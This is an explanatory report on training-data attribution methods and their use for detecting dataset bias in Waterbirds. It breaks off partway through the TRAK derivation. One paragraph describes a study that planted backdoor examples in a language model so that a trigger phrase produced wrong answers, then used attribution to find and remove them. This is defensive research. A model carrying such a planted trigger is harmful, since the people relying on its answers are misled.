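# Tracing a model's predictions to its training examples, and testing whether the patterns reveal dataset bias

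## What it means to trace a prediction to training data

Training-data attribution is a family of machine learning methods that trace a model's predictions to the examples it learned from. For a given prediction, such a method scores every training example by estimating how much its presence in the training set changed the prediction. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how far single data points can sway a result. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers now use these methods to explain single errors, find mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data, choose better training sets, and look for patterns in a dataset that make a model fail on some kinds of input.

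Koh and Liang frame tracing as a counterfactual question about how a prediction would differ if a given training example had been absent. Making this question exact requires choosing a number to represent the prediction and defining "absent" for a model that has already finished training.

### Training, loss and margin

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an image, it returns a probability for each class. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and it gives a photograph of a gull a probability of 0.9 for "waterbird". The loss on that photograph measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual formula is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class and log is the natural logarithm, so the gull's loss is about 0.11. If p were 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3.

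Training lowers the total loss over the training set in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The training program then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Some parameters usually start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models.

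The target example is the input whose prediction someone wants to trace, and the model output function is the single number tracked for it. The usual choice is the margin, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The margin is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9, about 4.6 when p is 0.99, and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Datamodels* that recording only whether the prediction is right discards the model's confidence. The probability keeps the confidence but flattens out near 0 and 1, whereas raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the margin. With two classes, a positive margin means a correct prediction, but with more classes a correct prediction can have a negative margin, because the correct class can have the highest probability even when that probability is below one half.

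The margin also determines the loss, which equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses this relationship. Because the loss falls whenever the margin rises, ranking training examples by their exact effect on a target's margin gives the same order as ranking them by their exact effect on its loss. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this agreement in a controlled experiment on small images of clothing, using a soft margin with the same one-to-one relationship to the loss. A raw class score gave a significantly different ranking.

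### Leaving one example out

The direct way to answer the counterfactual is to carry it out. Train a model on the full training set and record the target's margin. Then delete one training example, train again from scratch, and record the margin again. The leave-one-out effect of the example is

margin with the full training set − margin without the example.

In an invented example, the target is a duck in a forest, and the classifier trained on everything gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.30, a margin of −0.847. Without one training image, a cormorant in front of bamboo, the probability falls to 0.27 and the margin to −0.995. The cormorant's effect is therefore about +0.15, which means it helped. Removing a sparrow in a forest instead raises the probability to 0.31, so the sparrow's effect is about −0.05, which means it hurt. "Helped" means only that the example raised the margin of the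 correct label on this one target. The same cormorant may well hurt the prediction on another photograph. Sign conventions vary between papers. Li and colleagues measure the effect of removing an example, so under their convention a helpful example has a negative influence.

Leave-one-out retraining takes too much computing for anything but a small dataset, because it requires one retraining per training example. Each retrained model can be reused for any number of target predictions. Ilyas and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images. With heavily optimised code, they cut one training run on half the data to 17 seconds on a single graphics processor. Leave-one-out needs 50,000 runs, each on all but one of the images. If each run takes about twice as long as one on half the data, the total is about 20 days of computing, for a small network on a small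 dataset. Training sets more typically hold millions to billions of examples, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

One run per deleted example is not really enough either. Leaving out a single example generally changes a model's overall behaviour very little, as the same textbook notes, but a new random seed can change it a good deal. Park and colleagues observe that differences between seeds cannot, by definition, come from the data. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, and Li and colleagues include the average in their definition of influence. With 100 runs per deletion, the 20 days on CIFAR-10 become more than five years. The noise is also a reason for caution when using leave-one-out retraining to judge other methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which deals with language models, warns that a method can agree better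 with leave-one-out results without getting better at retrieving the relevant examples.

Practical methods estimate the effects of training examples on a prediction, either from the gradients of a modest number of trained models or by fitting a simple formula to thousands of models trained on random subsets of the training data.

### Scores, and the assumption that they add up

An attribution score is an estimate of how much including one example in the training set changes the model's output on a target example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reading, in which the size of a score gives the strength of the influence and the sign shows whether the training example reinforces the behaviour (positive) or works against it (negative). The scores of all training examples for one target form its attribution vector. An attribution matrix combines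 the vectors of many targets, with one row per target and one column per training example. For the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 500 million entries.

Most interesting questions concern removing sets of examples rather than single ones, such as what would happen without these 200 images or without every photograph taken in a forest. A training set of n examples has 2^n subsets, far too many to examine. Nearly all attribution methods therefore assume additivity, which means that the effect of a set is the sum of its members' scores. In the invented example, removing the cormorant and the sparrow together should lower the duck's margin by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. More generally, these methods predict the output of a model trained on a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it, and some versions also add a constant.

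Park and colleagues trace the assumption that training examples have additive effects to two sources. Datamodels, the linear formulas that Ilyas and colleagues fit to retrained models, assume this by construction, as do Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Influence functions assume it indirectly, by treating the output as a linear function of the weight on each training example, so that the effects of separate changes add. Neither source is a reason to think real training behaves this way. Two near-identical photographs may each have a score close to zero because either can stand in for the other, but deleting both could change the output a great deal.

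Averaging the rows of an attribution matrix over many targets needs no such assumption. It estimates how one training example affects the targets' average margin, and the average is exact whenever the individual scores are. So "this image hurts the model on waterbirds over land" is a safer claim than "these 300 images together hurt the model by this much on waterbirds over land", even when both are based on the same matrix.

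### Groups and bias in the Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that rely on the background instead of the object. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often against both.

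A group is a set of examples that share a label and an incidental feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The paper gives the total of 4,795 training images and the figure of 56. The other counts below are calculated from the 95-to-5 split and rounded.

| Group | Training images | Correct under a rule that looks only at the background? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | about 3,490 | Yes |
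| Waterbird over water | about 1,060 | Yes |
| Landbird over water | about 180 | No |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | No |

The link between background and label is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training set but not in general. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in two of the groups. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their share of the training set, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) reports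 a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% for ordinary training.

Later methods do far better, though their figures are hard to compare across papers. Group DRO, which trains a model to minimize the loss on the worst group, scores 91.4% in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) but 72.5% in Jain and colleagues' results. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% even on a version of the dataset in which every training bird matches its background. Waterbirds is therefore no longer a hard benchmark, but it is still useful for testing attribution because people planted its bias and can check for it.

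In this report, dataset bias means a pattern in the training set that causes the model to err more on some group, often through a spurious correlation. Low accuracy on a group does not establish dataset bias, since the group may simply be harder or its test labels may be wrong. The Waterbirds dataset has wrong labels. *MaskTune* (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because their species have similar names, and released a corrected version. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports three mislabelled species and attributes to them an unexpectedly higher worst-group accuracy on a deliberately shifted version of the dataset than on the original.

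Changing the training data and measuring how the errors change gives better evidence. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing small training subsets, compared ordinary random subsets of Waterbirds with random subsets drawn to a more favourable quota for each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 52.3% to 63.7%, so the mix of groups does account for some of the errors. The choice of images within each group also affects accuracy. Filling the same quotas with difficult images gave 52.2%, while easy images gave 64.0%. Scoring individual training examples might detect this difference, which counting the members of each group would miss.

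### Which examples, which feature, and whether it does harm

An attribution vector shows which training examples mattered to a prediction, to the extent that its estimates are accurate. Two other questions are easily confused with this one: which feature of those examples mattered, and whether the model's reliance on that feature is harmful.

Suppose the target is an image of a mallard on a lake, and the ten highest-scoring training images also show mallards on lakes. This is roughly what we should expect, since influential training examples tend to look like the target. The ten images share a species, a posture, a range of colours and a lake background, and the scores don't distinguish between these features. Someone who already suspects that the background matters will therefore focus on the lakes, even though the scores don't single them out.

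To find out which feature mattered, one has to change that feature and leave the rest alone. ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* describes a case from *ModelDiff*, a method for comparing training procedures. Two image classifiers differed only in whether their training used data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the images. Attribution found training images suggesting that the model trained with augmentation relied on webs to predict "spider". To test this, the researchers added web patterns to test images, and only that model's predictions changed much. For Waterbirds, the equivalent test would be to move the same mallard from the lake to the forest.

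Tracing a prediction to training data means looking for the training examples that made the model respond as it did. Attribution to parts of the input instead takes the trained model as given and marks the words or pixels in the input that moved its output. Word heatmaps, which *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts with influence functions, are an example of input attribution.

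A model can rely on a feature without doing harm. A web is decent evidence of a spider, and a classifier that uses it may do better on ordinary wildlife photographs. Reliance does harm when the model meets inputs for which the link fails and its errors hurt someone. CelebA, the other image dataset Sagawa and colleagues used, makes this easier to see. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs of celebrities show blond men. A model trained in the ordinary way was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on the worst of the four groups of hair colour and gender.

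Worst-group accuracy can measure such a failure once someone has chosen the groups, but it cannot determine which groups to choose. Jain and colleagues note that, for any classifier that makes mistakes, one can make worst-group accuracy zero by putting the mistakes in their own group. They also suggest candidate groups automatically, using the principal component of an attribution matrix, which is the direction in which the attribution vectors vary most. Someone still has to examine a suggested group and decide whether errors on it matter.

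## Choosing the question and the estimation method

Two attribution methods can rank the same training examples differently without either being wrong, because they may be estimating different quantities. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch, as distinct from approximation error, where a method estimates the right quantity inaccurately. In their terms, a specification defines the output to track, the change to the training data, and the training process that turns this change into a different model. Anyone tracing predictions must also decide whether to explain one trained model or the average over random seeds, and how much of the training data the comparison models should keep.

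### Which output to track

Li and colleagues wanted to compare exact answers to different questions, so they needed a model simple enough for exact computation. For the clothing-image experiment mentioned earlier, they chose logistic regression, where training has a single best solution that a computer can find to high precision. They ranked 1,000 training examples by their influence on each of 1,000 targets, then compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

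The soft margin ranks examples exactly as the loss does, but every other output tested changed the ranking. The hard margin, the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the loss. The raw score of the correct class alone had a correlation of 0.41, so about three pairs of examples in ten came out in the opposite order. A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.94 for the hard margin and 0.50 for the raw score.

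The exact match between loss and margin holds for a single training run but can fail for averages over several. Suppose that over two seeds the target's margin is 0 and 4 without example A, and 1.9 both times without example B. The average margin is then higher without A (2.0 against 1.9), but so is the average loss (0.36 against 0.14), because the run with margin 0 has a much higher loss than the others. Someone averaging over seeds therefore has to choose whether to use loss or margin.

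The best output to track depends on the attribution method. Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of a CIFAR-10 training set and used attribution to find the errors, tracking the model's outputs on 5,000 images with verified labels. They measured success by average precision, for which a random ordering scores about 0.20 and a perfect one scores 1. TracIn, which sums gradient products over saved checkpoints, scored 0.35 when tracking the loss and 0.60 when tracking the raw class score. LiSSA, which approximates influence functions, scored 0.54 with the loss and 0.42 with the raw score, and did best with the hard margin (0.59). Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked most harmful and retraining the model raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn tracked the raw score, but only 1.1 points when it tracked the loss.

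When a language model writes an explanation followed by an answer, the choice of output to trace largely determines which faults attribution can find. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations borrowed from unrelated questions. Tracing the answer token found the wrong answers well (average precision 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method), while tracing the loss on the explanation hardly found them (0.11 to 0.13). The explanation loss worked better for finding the borrowed explanations. In a separate test, they planted examples that taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Removing the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest for the answer token cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as removing every planted example.

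For Waterbirds, the margin of the correct class is a sensible default, since the failure of interest is low confidence in the right bird.

### Removing an example or changing its weight

Each training example can have a weight that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of removal by computing how fast the output changes as the weight moves slightly away from 1, then assuming that rate holds down to 0. Reweighting is popular because calculus gives this rate without retraining.

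In the logistic regression experiment, Li and colleagues compared the exact effect of removing a training example with the exact effect of increasing its weight by various amounts. The rankings matched almost perfectly for the smallest increase (τ of 0.98), but agreement fell to 0.77 for an increase ten thousand times larger. Even at the smallest increase, removal and reweighting gave conflicting results in 22% of cases on whether an example helped or hurt. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence of the direction of an effect, even in a model this simple.

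In their check on a CIFAR-10 network, the effects of removal and reweighting were almost unrelated (τ = −0.05 and 0.06). However, they adjusted the existing model locally rather than retraining it from scratch, so the result provides little evidence about removal in the usual sense.

A more basic obstacle, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) observe in *MAGIC*, is that many standard training procedures are not smooth, so a tiny change in the weights can change the gradient a great deal. The rate of change at weight 1 is then a poor guide to what happens at weight 0, and no method that adds up scores can predict removals well.

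### One trained model or the average over seeds

Someone investigating a deployed classifier wants to know which images made this model misread a duck. Someone auditing a dataset wants to know which images would make newly trained models misread ducks in general. Ilyas and Engstrom separate these questions by splitting the expected error of a prediction. If f is the output after training on some chosen subset and g is a method's prediction of it, then averaging over seeds gives

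E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The first term on the right is the method's error about the average model. The second is the variation between seeds, which does not come from the data. Methods that predict average behaviour can reduce only the first term, at best to zero.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, a setting they call single-model attribution. The output then depends only on the data, so a method could in principle predict it perfectly. Averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would also perfectly predict the average model's output, but knowing the average does not determine how a particular run would have turned out.

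For claims about dataset bias, the right target is usually a training example's average effect across training runs. If an image worsens predictions for waterbirds over land in one run and makes no difference in the next nine, the effect has more to do with the random seed than with the dataset.

An average over training runs can hide an example's effect on how much the outputs vary. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing one model from a distribution and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outputs. They define influence as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. To estimate these, they train models from different seeds, use gradients to estimate what each run would have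 produced without the example, and compare the two sets of outputs.

On a small curve-fitting problem, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the mean only modestly but made the outputs much more variable. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On handwritten digits, the method identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the prediction. These demonstrations are small, but they cover a case that ordinary scores miss, where an example mainly affects how consistently the model gets a target right.

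### How much of the data to keep

Retraining methods compare models trained on random subsets of the data, and the size of those subsets affects the scores. In the earlier example of two near-identical photographs, the output might be 1 if at least one of them is in the training set and 0 otherwise. Adding the first photograph then changes the output only when the second is missing. If each subset keeps a share α of the data, the second is missing with probability 1 − α, so the first photograph's average effect is also 1 − α. That is 0.01 when subsets keep 99% of the data, 0.5 when they keep half, and 0.9 when they keep a tenth.

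All three answers are correct. Keeping nearly all the training examples shows what deleting a few from the real training set would do, and keeping fewer reveals examples whose contribution others duplicate. But smaller subsets also make the comparison models less like the model of interest. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set contains, on average, fewer than six of its 56 images of waterbirds over land, and a model trained on so few may fail on that group for reasons that don't apply to the model of interest. Ilyas and colleagues estimated datamodels at 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% and found that each share gave better predictions for some kinds of removal and worse predictions for others.

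### Influence functions

An influence function answers the reweighting question for a model that has finished training. Write θ for the trained parameters, x for the target, z for a training example, and n for the number of training examples. Let f(x) be the target's margin and L(z) the loss on the training example. The estimated effect of having z in the training set is

score(x, z) = −(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

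The training gradient, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on z. The target gradient, ∇f(x), is the gradient of the target's margin, and the superscript T transposes it so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the training gradient into how far z moves the parameters. z moves them little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and a lot in directions where the loss is flat.

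Suppose the model has a single parameter, n is 1,000, the training gradient is −0.5, the target gradient is 3 and the curvature is 0.25. The score is −(1/1,000) × 3 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = +0.006. Training on z pushes the parameter up, which raises the target's margin, so z helps. If the curvature were 2.5, the same gradients would give a score of 0.0006.

The standard derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has found it. Logistic regression satisfies this, and influence functions predict the effect of removing training examples from it very accurately. Neural networks don't satisfy it, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues partially justify using the formula on them. Their proof assumes that training runs long enough with a shrinking step size and settles at a local minimum, along with further technical conditions. Under these assumptions, the result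 of tracking a change in an example's weight through the whole run approaches the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is completely flat. In their test on a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training, but many practical training runs stop well before that point.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 100 trillion entries, so nobody computes or inverts it directly. LiSSA approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient through repeated small corrections. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert, and TRAK shrinks the gradients by random projection before doing the matrix algebra. These shortcuts make it possible to score many targets at once, the setting in which influence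 functions are most useful for large models.

### Gradients at saved checkpoints

Checkpoint methods follow the training run rather than only its end point. Consider one step of gradient descent on a training example z with step size η (the learning rate). The step changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), so to a first approximation it lowers the target's loss by η times the inner product of ∇L(x) and ∇L(z), the sum of the products of their matching entries. TracIn adds up these reductions over checkpoints c saved during training:

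score(x, z) = Σ_c η_c ∇L(x; θ_c)ᵀ ∇L(z; θ_c).

A positive score means that a step on z would have reduced the target's loss. The method needs no Hessian and only one training run with saved checkpoints, so searching for mislabelled examples with it takes little compute. With a suitable output, it was better than LiSSA at finding them in the CIFAR-10 experiment above.

TracIn and influence functions measure different effects. In the logistic regression experiment, Li and colleagues compared the exact effect of one gradient step with the influence-function response, which lets the model settle into a new optimum. The two rankings were nearly unrelated (τ = 0.04), while taking five steps instead of one hardly changed the order (τ = 0.96). Disagreement between TracIn and an influence function is therefore not evidence that either has failed.

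TracIn also ignores what the rest of training does to an early change, since later steps can amplify it or wash it out. An older method called SGD-influence does take this into account. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure that takes steps on small random batches of examples. For an example z in the batch at step s of a run with T steps, SGD-influence computes

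score(x, z) = η_s ∇L(x; θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z; θ_s).

H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t, and I is the identity matrix. Each bracketed factor propagates the effect of z through one later training step.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such scores in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by removing an example from one training step, continuing the run as before, and measuring the change in loss. They sort the errors into three categories. The scoring formula may not match the actual training setup, the straight-line approximation may be poor, or the hardware may introduce rounding errors and small random differences. The hardware effects turned out to matter little.

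The main mismatch came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Existing formulas assume plain SGD, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and checked the rank correlation between its estimates and the measured effects.

| Model and learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
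|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The first row shows a sixfold improvement, but both of its scores are close to useless. The remaining error comes mostly from the straight-line approximation, which gets worse with larger learning rates and with more training steps after the removal. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining and correlates with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, so a user can tell which scores to distrust.

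Their test removes an example from a single training step, but a dataset audit requires estimating the effect of removing it from every pass through the data. So even the better correlations in the table do not show that the scores would predict the effect of a full removal.

### Datamodels

Datamodels need no gradients at all. Ilyas and colleagues estimate one in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
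2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record each model's output on the target, for which they use the hard margin.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset.

With m subsets, the fit chooses one coefficient β_j for each training example to minimize

(1/m) Σᵢ (predicted outputᵢ − actual outputᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where the predicted output is the sum of the coefficients of the examples in subset i, plus a constant. The coefficients are the attribution scores. The second term penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training images have no bearing on a given target. Its strength, λ, comes from testing the fit on subsets held back for the purpose. The penalty matters a great deal with 50,000 coefficients to estimate. Without it, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new subsets worse than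 a well-tuned fit to 10,000.

In their 2022 study of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images. They then drew new subsets, trained 100 models on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between these averages and the margins predicted by a simple sum was above 0.99, which is surprisingly high given that the sum stands in for the whole process of training a neural network. However, pooling many test images raises the correlation, because some images are easy and others hard whatever the subset. The linear relationship still holds in the paper's plots of a few individual images.

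The datamodels also predicted the effects of removing images chosen for their relevance to a target, even though they were fit using only random halves of the training set. When 10 to 1,280 images were removed, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images.

A linear formula cannot represent every joint effect. For example, no sum of separate scores can express that a prediction needs at least one of two groups of training data and also at least one of two others. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits non-linear formulas to retrained models. On a task with twelve groups, the direct predictions of these formulas had a correlation of 0.16 with the results, compared with 0.03 for sums of individual scores. Both correlations are low and the comparison used only two seeds, so there is little reason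 yet to give up the linear formula.

Datamodels suit questions about the average model, and about removals so large that gradients at the full training set predict their effects poorly. Training the 300,000 models, each on half the data, takes about 59 days on one graphics processor at 17 seconds per model, whether the study has one target or 10,000.

### Replaying the training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the exact derivative of a target's output with respect to the weight of every training example, through every step of training. It computes the gradient of the target's output at the finished model, then works backwards through training. At each step it reloads the parameters and the batch, records the contribution of each example's weight, and passes the gradient back to the step before. Each example's score is the sum of its contributions. Storing every intermediate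 state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest.

MAGIC is currently the most accurate method for predicting how removing a small part of the training data would change one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained with all sources of randomness fixed, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses (the linear datamodeling score). MAGIC scored 0.96, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

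Later work broadly supports these figures. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, measured 0.91 for CIFAR-10 over 500 targets and ten seeds. The score fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images, because the straight-line approximation gets worse further from the full training set. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score stayed above 0.99 at both levels. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, also produced MAGIC scores comparable to the published ones for GPT-2 fine-tuning.

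The older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, score lower partly because they estimate average behaviour across training runs, while the test compared them with a single fixed run, including the part that depends on the seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the linear datamodeling score against outputs averaged over training randomness, which is a fairer test for such methods. MAGIC's 0.91 and the datamodels' 0.99 aren't comparable because they are based on different outputs, removals and kinds of correlation.

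MAGIC's main drawback is that it needs a separate replay for each target, and each replay takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A replay for one CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. Their running time hardly grows with the number of targets, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 targets. For all 10,000 test images, MAGIC would need about 104 days, longer than it takes to train the 300,000 models for the datamodels.

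Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays needed, since one replay can handle any weighted combination of targets. Their method, SPELL, picks 50 informative combinations of 500 targets and estimates the individual scores from them. With a tenth as many replays, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 0.91 to 0.34, and doubling that number raises it only to 0.45.

The same fact is more helpful for questions about groups. Someone who wants to know which training images lower the average margin of waterbirds on land backgrounds can get the exact derivative of that average from a single replay. Repeating this for several seeds would answer the question for the average model. Seeing how the targets within the group differ from one another requires the whole attribution matrix.

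MAGIC also needs smooth training, and making a standard procedure smooth can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution, though the scores then miss the influence of the data in those early steps. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves a bound on the error of predicted deletions, but the proof also requires the assumption that training is stable.

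The table matches common questions to methods. A replay counts separately from training a model.

| Question | Method | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples affected this prediction by this particular model? | MAGIC | 1, plus one replay per target |
| Which examples affect a known group's average output? | MAGIC on the average | 1 per seed, plus one replay each |
| Which examples affect thousands of predictions, on average over seeds? | TRAK, or EK-FAC averaged over seeds | A few to about 100 |
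| What happens on average when a large share of the data is missing? | Datamodels | 10,000 or more (300,000 in the CIFAR-10 study) |
| Which examples affect a logistic regression? | Influence function | 1 |
| Which labels are probably wrong? | TracIn | 1, with saved checkpoints |
| What did an example contribute at one training step? | SGD-influence, or its AdamW version | 1, with a record of the run |
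| Which examples make results vary between seeds? | Distributional attribution | Several, from different seeds |

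## Computing TRAK scores step by step

TRAK estimates the attribution vectors of thousands of targets using between a few and about a hundred trained models. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. A kernel measures how similar two examples are, here by the inner product of their gradients, and "after" means that the gradients come from the end of training. Park and colleagues build the method on a formula from a 1981 paper by Daryl Pregibon. The formula accurately estimates the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression, and it takes little computation. TRAK approximates a neural network by a logistic regression and applies the formula to the approximation.

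### Treating the network as a logistic regression

Write θ* for the parameters at the end of training and f(z; θ) for the margin of example z under parameters θ. TRAK replaces the margin with a straight-line approximation around θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + g(z)ᵀ(θ − θ*), where g(z) = ∇f(z; θ*).

The gradient g(z) stays the same as θ varies, so collecting the terms without θ into a constant b(z) gives a margin of g(z)ᵀθ + b(z). This is the form of a logistic regression in which the input for each image is its gradient, a list with one number per network parameter, instead of its pixels.

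Logistic regression normally separates two classes, but the margin allows a single regression to handle any number of them. The loss equals log(1 + e^(−margin)) however many classes there are. This is also the loss of a logistic regression that predicts whether each example belongs to its correct class or to any other, where the right answer is always "the correct class". An alternative is to split a problem with c classes into c² two-class problems, but that would mean a million of them for ImageNet, a standard image benchmark with 1,000 classes. The target needs a label too, since the margin depends on which class counts as correct.

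The choice of output matters more here than in most methods. Park and colleagues advise linearising as much of the calculation as possible, but not the loss itself. A linear loss has no minimum, so the approximation would have no trained model to compare with. Linearising only the margin keeps the curved part of the loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), exact.

Earlier work on gradients as features suggests that the straight line fits a real network fairly well when the network has many more parameters than there are training examples. But the gradients often change rapidly early in training and stay roughly the same later, and TRAK models only the later stage. It also ignores momentum, weight decay and the division of the data into batches. Park and colleagues suggest looking for the sources of the remaining error in these omissions.

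### Compressing the gradients

A network with 10 million parameters produces gradients with 10 million entries, so the regression is still far too large to solve. TRAK shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix P with k columns:

φ(z) = Pᵀg(z).

Each of the k entries of φ(z) is a random weighted sum of all the entries of the gradient. The weights come from a normal distribution, or are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their overall scale cancels in the final score. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), such a projection very probably preserves the inner products between gradients approximately. Park and colleagues argue that this is enough for TRAK because, if the gradients stay fixed and training takes very small steps, the outputs change over time in a way that depends on the gradients only through their inner products.

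Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that the theorem does not guarantee accurate attribution scores. Each score depends on the inverse of a matrix built from the gradients, and a projection can preserve every inner product quite well but still distort that inverse. They prove that the projected scores match the unprojected ones for all training gradients only if the projection keeps every independent direction in the matrix distinct, which requires k to be at least the number of such directions. If k is smaller, no percentage bound on the error can hold for every pair of gradients.

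When parameters outnumber training examples, the number of independent directions is usually about n, the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10 the condition would require a k of about 50,000, but Park and colleagues used 20,000. A standard remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. Hu and colleagues prove that k then only has to grow with the effective dimension,

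Σⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ),

where λⱼ is the curvature in direction j. Directions with curvature far above λ count as about one each and those far below count as almost nothing. With curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 1, for example, the three directions count as 1.5.

Scores for new test images can have a further error, because part of a test image's gradient may lie in directions that no training gradient shares. This part has no effect on the exact score, but the random matrix mixes it with the rest of the gradient. Hu and colleagues call this error leakage and show that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

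### The score from one model

TRAK uses the compressed gradients to estimate the effect of leaving out training example i. Let φᵢ be the example's compressed gradient and pᵢ the probability that the trained network assigns to its correct class. The estimate uses Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a bowl-shaped quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to its minimum. The derivation has four steps.

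1. At the end of training the examples' pulls on the parameters balance, so Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)φⱼ = 0. Example j pulls in the direction φⱼ with strength 1 − pⱼ.
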